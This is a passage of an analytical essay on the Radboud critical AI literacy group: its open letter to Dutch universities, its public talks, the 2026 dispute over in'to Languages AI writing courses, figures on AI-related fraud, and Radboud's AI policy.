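- Slow science means taking the time that understanding needs. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend that when a theory of some mental ability turns out to require impossible amounts of computing, researchers go back and revise the theory.

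Participants could use decoloniality for the 2026 school's objective on social harms, and conceptual clarity for its objective on the meanings of AI. Downes objects that the list treats symptoms, and that one could just as well build a set of literacies on peace, fairness or gender equality. The objection is reasonable for decoloniality, which people could apply to almost any industry. It is less convincing for conceptual clarity, which helps people work out what a supplier is selling in a way that a commitment to peace does not.

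### The 2026 proofs

In September 2025 the researchers also said that AI cannot produce "actual, qualitative academic work", according to Radboud University's press release. "Qualitative" probably means "high-quality" here, as the Dutch *kwalitatief* often does.

AI has since produced such work in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan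 Kagan-Kans, November 2026) reported that five outside experts had accepted the proof that month.

So the statement is false as a general claim about AI. The proofs came about a year after the researchers made it and don't show whether it was true at the time. But the researchers were urging universities to push back against the industry's claims, and a university that had repeated this statement would have been wrong within about a year.

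Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof but not a history essay or a theory of memory, so the proofs are weaker evidence about most other academic work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on. This gives some support to Guest and colleagues, who had listed plagiarism among AI's harms.

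The proofs show how little a result like the intractability theorem can rule out. They don't refute the theorem itself, since 10,000 agents can solve a problem in fluid dynamics without behaving like a person. But finding a proof of limited length is also NP-hard in general, and AI still found proofs that mathematicians had wanted for decades. Guerzhoy makes the same point about human behaviour, that a general problem can be intractable while the particular case people care about is not. This point applies equally to van Rooij and Guest's claim that nobody can automate the search for theories.

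### Which arguments depend on what AI can do

The case against industry funding does not depend on how well AI works. A company with an excellent product still has reasons to prefer flattering research, and a university that depends on the company's money still has reasons not to upset it. This argument is also the strongest part of the group's case on academic freedom. The argument from consent does not depend on AI's abilities either, because staff and students can reasonably expect a say in how they teach and learn even when the product works.

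Trotta (2025) suggests another argument of this kind in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, which describes the aim of academia as "advancing knowledge for humans". On that view, a university that produced a correct proof no mathematician understood would still have work to do.

The claims about decoys, about automating science and about the quality of AI's academic work all depend on what AI can do, and the claim about quality has already failed. Guest's argument about deskilling depends only partly on what AI can do. Students who let a machine write for them do not learn to write, however well the machine writes, and they may practise even less if it rarely makes mistakes. But Guest adds that they will be helpless when something breaks, "which will be often". "Often" was a judgement about the AI of 2025, and it gets weaker as the systems become more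 reliable. A teacher who wanted the argument to last would leave out that judgement and explain why students should be able to write and reason for themselves even when a machine can do it for them.

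## The open letter, the public talks and the dispute over Radboud's own AI courses

Guest and colleagues put their demands to Dutch universities in the open letter of 27 June 2025, more than two months before the position paper appeared. In the *Open Letter* they ask universities and their executive boards to:

- keep AI out of the universities' own software, whether it comes from Microsoft, OpenAI or Apple
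- ban AI for student assignments, as universities already ban essay mills (companies that write students' essays for money)
- stop repeating the industry's exaggerated claims
- protect the freedom of staff to apply these principles in teaching, in research and on their work computers
- support critical thinking about AI without industry money, with "reasoned resistance" always an option.

They also want universities to reconsider direct financial ties with AI companies. Few academics would openly argue for more hype or less academic freedom, so the disagreement is about the software and the ban.

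It is not entirely clear who wrote the letter. Vox, the university's independent magazine, credits it to Guest in *Scientists critical of Radboud's 'in'to Languages' AI courses*, while the position paper describes it as co-authored. Guest is listed first among the 31 signatories and may well have led the writing. About half of the signatories worked at Radboud. Two belonged to the AI research group at HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht and had "responsible applied artificial intelligence" in their job titles. People who help others use AI well could sign the letter because its title is only against uncritical adoption.

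The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by mid-2026, according to Vox. That is a lot for an academic petition, but it doesn't show what share of Dutch academics agree, since those who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign. Guest also sent the letter to Radboud's Executive Board and told Vox that the board had not replied.

### A hesitant supporter

Egon Willighagen (2025), a researcher who works with chemical data, wanted to sign the open letter but got stuck on its first paragraphs several times. In *AI Technologies in Academia*, Willighagen explains that the letter doesn't define AI. The letter also says that universities are going against the spirit of the EU's AI Act, a 144-page law that Willighagen had not yet read.

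Willighagen looked into the Act and concluded that it does not apply to academia, so the letter must have been referring to the spirit of the Act. But the exemption Willighagen quotes is narrower than that. It covers AI systems made solely for scientific research, not general chatbots that students use for essays. Radboud has a project for complying with the Act, which it describes in *Responsible Use of AI*.

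A bigger problem is that the authors don't define "AI". They complain that people misuse the term "artificial intelligence", which properly refers to a field of study, and then demand a ban on "AI" in assignments. Taken literally, the ban would stop Guest's own students from training a neural network for a course. The comparison with essay mills suggests that the authors meant chatbots, which they could have specified in a sentence.

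Willighagen did not accept the literal ban either, because it matters when and how students use AI, but agreed that students must not use it for essays and reports that test what they have learned. Willighagen suspected that a ban might distract from the more basic question of whether a written report is still a good test.

Mathematics students at Radboud already need at least a 5 in a course's written exam when homework also counts towards the grade, according to Radboud University's *Suggestions for measures to reduce the risk of GenAI based fraud* (2025). Students therefore can't pass just by having a chatbot do their homework, and nobody has to prove that they used one. This fits rather well with the letter's view that academics should not have to "police" cheating, which a ban would require somebody to do. But it is hard to see how the rule would work for a thesis.

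Willighagen ended by urging readers to sign the letter, and considered agreeing with its general direction more important than agreeing with each demand.

### Essays, talks and articles

Guest's resource page on olivia.science links to three longer pages about issues that "seem to keep coming up". "Why does cheating matter?" is for students who have felt pressure to use AI. By starting from that pressure, Guest avoids treating students as lazy, a claim that the letter attributes to AI companies. The page on the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its messages from a person's, collects extracts from Guest's work and from feminist and other critics. It should help readers who assume that convincing conversation proves that a machine has a mind. "We've been here before!" collects points about the industry's rhetoric. A teacher or journalist could use them to put a new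 claim in context.

The group's 2025 symposium was about "empowering people to resist hype and harms", and anyone can watch the recording on YouTube without paying a summer-school fee. On 6 February 2026, Andrea Reyes Elizondo, a Leiden University researcher who had signed the letter, spoke about the position paper by Guest and colleagues in an online seminar at Leiden. The seminar was part of a series for people who study how research works. Its announcement gives software updates bundled with chatbots as an example of adoption without consent. This example makes the complaint easier to understand than the phrase "uncritical adoption" does, because most office workers have seen it happen.

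The group uses podcasts and online discussions to talk through its argument at length with people who won't read an academic paper. Guest, van Rooij and Reyes Elizondo appeared together in "Hollowed", an episode of Mél Hogan's podcast *The Data Fix*. In 2026 Guest and van Rooij joined a discussion of AI, knowledge work and education for the series "Raging Against the Machine: A Popular School Against AI". Judging by its title, the discussion connected students' problems with those of people whose jobs involve writing and analysis.

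Guest and van Rooij wrote "AI Is Hollowing Out Higher Education" (October 2025) for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers in many countries. Radboud University lists a 6 August 2025 broadcast of the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* among the project's media coverage.

It is hard to tell whether any of this changed minds. A "Popular School Against AI" presumably attracts people who already oppose AI, and its hosts are unlikely to press Guest hard on the weak points in her argument. In the Radboud dispute, the people Guest and van Rooij criticised did reply.

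### The dispute with Radboud in'to Languages

Radboud in'to Languages is the university's centre for language and communication, and it must fund itself by selling courses. Its 2026 courses included a workshop on basic AI skills and another called "Writing Smarter with Generative AI", which was advertised to people who write for work as a way to get better results and save time. Guest criticised the writing workshop on social media, and someone raised a question about it at the university's General Assembly. Vox's report on the dispute probably appeared on or shortly before 13 July 2026, when the news site Drimble reposted it as *Scientists critical of Radboud's 'in'to Languages' AI courses* (2026).

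Van Rooij told Vox that the workshop presents writing with AI as acceptable, smart and efficient, and that students or academics who take it risk committing plagiarism. Van Rooij pointed to false citations, which increasingly appear in students' work and academic papers. Sylvia van der Weerden, director of in'to, replied that the courses are for staff and outside professionals, not students. Van der Weerden called the advertisement a "brief and compelling summary" and said the training also covers reliability, bias, privacy, sustainability and when AI is appropriate.

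The reply about students is only partly convincing. The workshops may well be for professionals, but in'to also works on AI for students. It developed a test of AI literacy and gave it to first-year science students, according to Radboud in'to Languages' *In'to Languages launches test to measure AI literacy*. It is also helping the university look into expanding the online AI modules for students, according to Radboud University's *Getting started with AI responsibly*.

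Van Rooij's charge is too broad, though. In *Becoming AI proficient?*, from Radboud in'to Languages, course manager René Vermeulen describes learning to write "from emails to reports" with AI. An office worker who gets help with an email is not plagiarising in any ordinary sense. It is much more serious for an academic to publish AI-written text with invented references as their own, and staff can do this as easily as students.

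Van Rooij also argued that using AI to make a text supposedly more authentic conflicts with honesty, a core value of the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences presented a revised code in October 2026, three months after the dispute. Vox's *Nieuwe gedragscode voor wetenschap benadrukt "eigenheid en autonomie"* (2026) reports that under the revised code, researchers should be careful with AI. That guidance is compatible with both refusing to use AI and most of what van der Weerden says in'to teaches.

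The advertisement named ChatGPT, which van Rooij called an example of "techno-fascist ideology", citing the political agenda of the company behind it and the racist and sexist biases in the model. Van der Weerden answered that in'to uses various tools and makes clear that Radboud staff may use only Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

A simpler objection than van Rooij's is that another in'to workshop has Radboud lecturers practise with tools they should mostly not use at work. In Radboud University's *Teaching more efficiently and creatively with generative AI*, teachers compare Copilot with ChatGPT and Claude and then make audio clips and short videos. Radboud authorises only Copilot Chat, only for text, and advises against AI images and audio. A Radboud lecturer could pay a discounted price of 405 euros for these three hours of practice. The objection doesn't apply to outside teachers, who aren't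 bound by Radboud's rules.

Van der Weerden may have meant this when telling Vox that in'to's position between the university and the outside market can cause friction. A full workshop of 16 people at the regular price of 450 euros brings in 7,200 euros, which gives in'to a reason to advertise what outside customers want. Van Rooij responded that it is "not the university's role to make money". But in'to has to fund itself, so this is a complaint about how the university pays for it.

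### Who counts as an expert

Guest said the recruitment text shows that in'to's staff are experts in language courses, not AI, although Radboud has a whole AI department. Van der Weerden agreed that the tutors are not AI researchers and said they don't present themselves as such. They know about language, communication and teaching, and they consult AI specialists through a group that meets every two weeks.

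Both have a point, because the workshops cover two subjects. A language teacher can show people how to write a clear instruction or spot a vague paragraph, probably better than a specialist in computational complexity can. But in'to also promises to explore what AI can and cannot do, and Guest's objection is stronger there. AI researchers can get this wrong too, as the group did with its failed claim about AI and academic work.

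Van der Weerden was open to more discussion with Radboud's researchers, but regretted that colleagues had attacked in'to on social media instead of coming to it directly. Van Rooij replied that they had criticised an organisation, not individuals, and that academic freedom covers public criticism. That is a good defence of their right to post, but it doesn't show that posting was the best way to get the workshop changed. Neither side told Vox of any change.

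### Two meanings of critical AI literacy

Van der Weerden told Vox that in'to endorses critical AI literacy and that the two sides' views "do not differ greatly". Van der Weerden took the term to mean constantly weighing opportunities against risks, but Van Rooij understood it as expert criticism of AI that helps people find ways to resist it in their daily work.

Suppose a civil servant has to write a report. Someone trained by in'to would ask whether AI suits the task, leave out confidential information, and check the chatbot's output. Someone trained by Guest and van Rooij would ask why the employer bought the chatbot, who bears the costs, and whether the civil servant would come to understand the subject by writing the report. The two might agree that this report is better written without AI, but they would be less likely to agree about the next one, because most of the second person's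 objections don't depend on the particular report.

In'to also tells people when not to use AI. But in "Becoming AI proficient?" van der Weerden calls AI skills "indispensable in these times". On that view, a professional can decline to use AI for a task but can't sensibly decline to learn it, whereas the Radboud group would accept both choices.

First-years taking In'to's test report how much they use generative AI and how good they think they are with it. The test then measures whether they can recognise AI content and think critically about AI's inputs and outputs. Students tended to overestimate themselves, and those with better language skills also scored higher on AI literacy. This could mean that good readers are better at judging a chatbot's text, or that the test partly measures reading. The test apparently has no questions about who profits from AI or whether a university should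 buy it, which are central to critical AI literacy as Guest and van Rooij teach it.

Van der Weerden's claim that the views are close would have been easier to defend a year earlier. The 2025 summer school still taught people to weigh AI's benefits and drawbacks, and in'to says it does nearly the same.

### Should every student take a course on AI?

When Vox asked whether students should take a course in AI literacy, Guest said yes, with some reservations. Guest doesn't want every lecturer to start teaching about AI's impact on their subject when their other courses are "far more important or interesting". Guest thinks universities should teach students to think critically before teaching them to think critically about AI.

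This is a sensible use of class time, since teaching about chatbots in a history course leaves less time for history. It also avoids letting the industry set the curriculum, which would be inconsistent with the group's objections to hype. But it is hard to reconcile with the group's definition of critical AI literacy, because if people need expert knowledge to see through claims about AI, general critical thinking won't be enough. Guest could reply that AI students need that expert knowledge, while history students mostly need the habit of checking sources.

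The School of AI is about to try something similar with its own bachelor's students. In November 2026, van Rooij advertised for a lecturer to help develop and teach a new course starting in February 2027 (*Vacancy for Lecturer Academic Skills*, 2026). Students will learn to read, write and think critically "all by themselves", without any cognitive offloading (handing mental work to something outside one's head). Taken literally, this would rule out making notes, so the target must be AI and similar shortcuts. The lecturer will bring in relevant parts of critical AI literacy and sit on the AI Examination Board.

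### How many students fail because of AI?

Guest told Vox that very large numbers of students fail because of AI-related fraud: "For some courses, it's almost 50 per cent." Guest did not name the courses, and Radboud does not seem to have published figures that would confirm or refute the claim. As a lecturer in the School of AI, Guest may well have seen the results. The contents page of Vox's special issue on AI, *Brein uit, ChatGPT aan* (2025), describes Radboud's examination boards as busier than ever because of AI plagiarism.

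Better data exist on how many students use AI. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws used the AI detector Pangram to check 3,000 words from each of several hundred master's theses from twelve Dutch universities. According to Vox's *RTL* (2026), Pangram detected traces of AI in 59% of the theses. In 14%, more than half of the text came from a chatbot, and in 6%, nearly all of it did. The true figures may be higher, because scientists say that Pangram recognises fewer than half of texts written entirely by AI. *Folia*, the University of Amsterdam's magazine, found AI text in 48 of 50 bachelor's theses in economics and business.

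These figures make it plausible that half the students in a course used AI, but many of them will not have failed for fraud. For that to happen, a teacher has to notice the AI use, an examination board has to decide that it broke the rules, and the decision has to survive any appeal. In the summer of 2026 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, cleared one student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations but was less lenient with two others, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026).

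Counts of reported cases are closer to what Guest was describing. *The fraudster is hiding in your pocket*, an article in Leiden's university newspaper, Mare, includes one person's report of forty cases so far that academic year. Twelve were plagiarism, and most of the others were probably unauthorised AI use. A failure rate can't be calculated from this count without the number of students. Guest's figure could be right for a small course with a lot of written homework, but it is Guest's own statement and should not be used to represent the whole university.

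If the figure is right, it also complicates the letter's picture of students who need protection from AI companies, because many students in those courses chose to use AI despite the risk of failing. They may have felt pressure to use it, as Guest suggests on the cheating page, but a ban alone would probably not stop them.

### Radboud's AI policy

The university provides Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which is in practice its response to the letter's first demand, although the board may not have answered the letter itself. Radboud asks staff and students who want to use AI to choose Copilot Chat because it prioritises data security. Van Rooij would like to restrict this too, and told Vox that paying for the subscription during budget cuts contradicts the university's wish to break away from big technology companies.

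Radboud University's *Responsible engagement with generative AI* sets out nine rules, which include not entering personal or confidential data, always checking the results, not letting AI systems make decisions, and being open about using AI. The second rule is to use generative AI only "when it is really necessary". Guest and van Rooij could have quoted this rule against in'to, because saving time on an ordinary text is convenient but hardly necessary.

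Radboud also offers online modules for teachers, students and researchers on topics such as academic integrity, privacy and sustainability. The University Library runs a workshop on chatbots that run entirely on a person's own computer. This partly serves Guest's aim of taking technology back from outside suppliers, though Guest might still object to the chatbots.

In its strategy, *Sustainability and AI are and will remain important topics*, Radboud University says it wants all students and staff to be AI literate and asks where it should "consciously choose not to use AI". It also plans to develop AI for schools with education technology companies and to help small businesses adopt AI. So Radboud accepts that it may refuse to use AI in particular cases, which is closer to van der Weerden's position than to Guest's.

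The nine rules are a stopgap until Radboud has a full AI policy for education, research and operations. The university was still working on that policy in late May 2026, and in the July report van Rooij said deans, directors, experts and policymakers were still developing guidelines. Radboud does not seem to have announced since then that it has adopted the policy.
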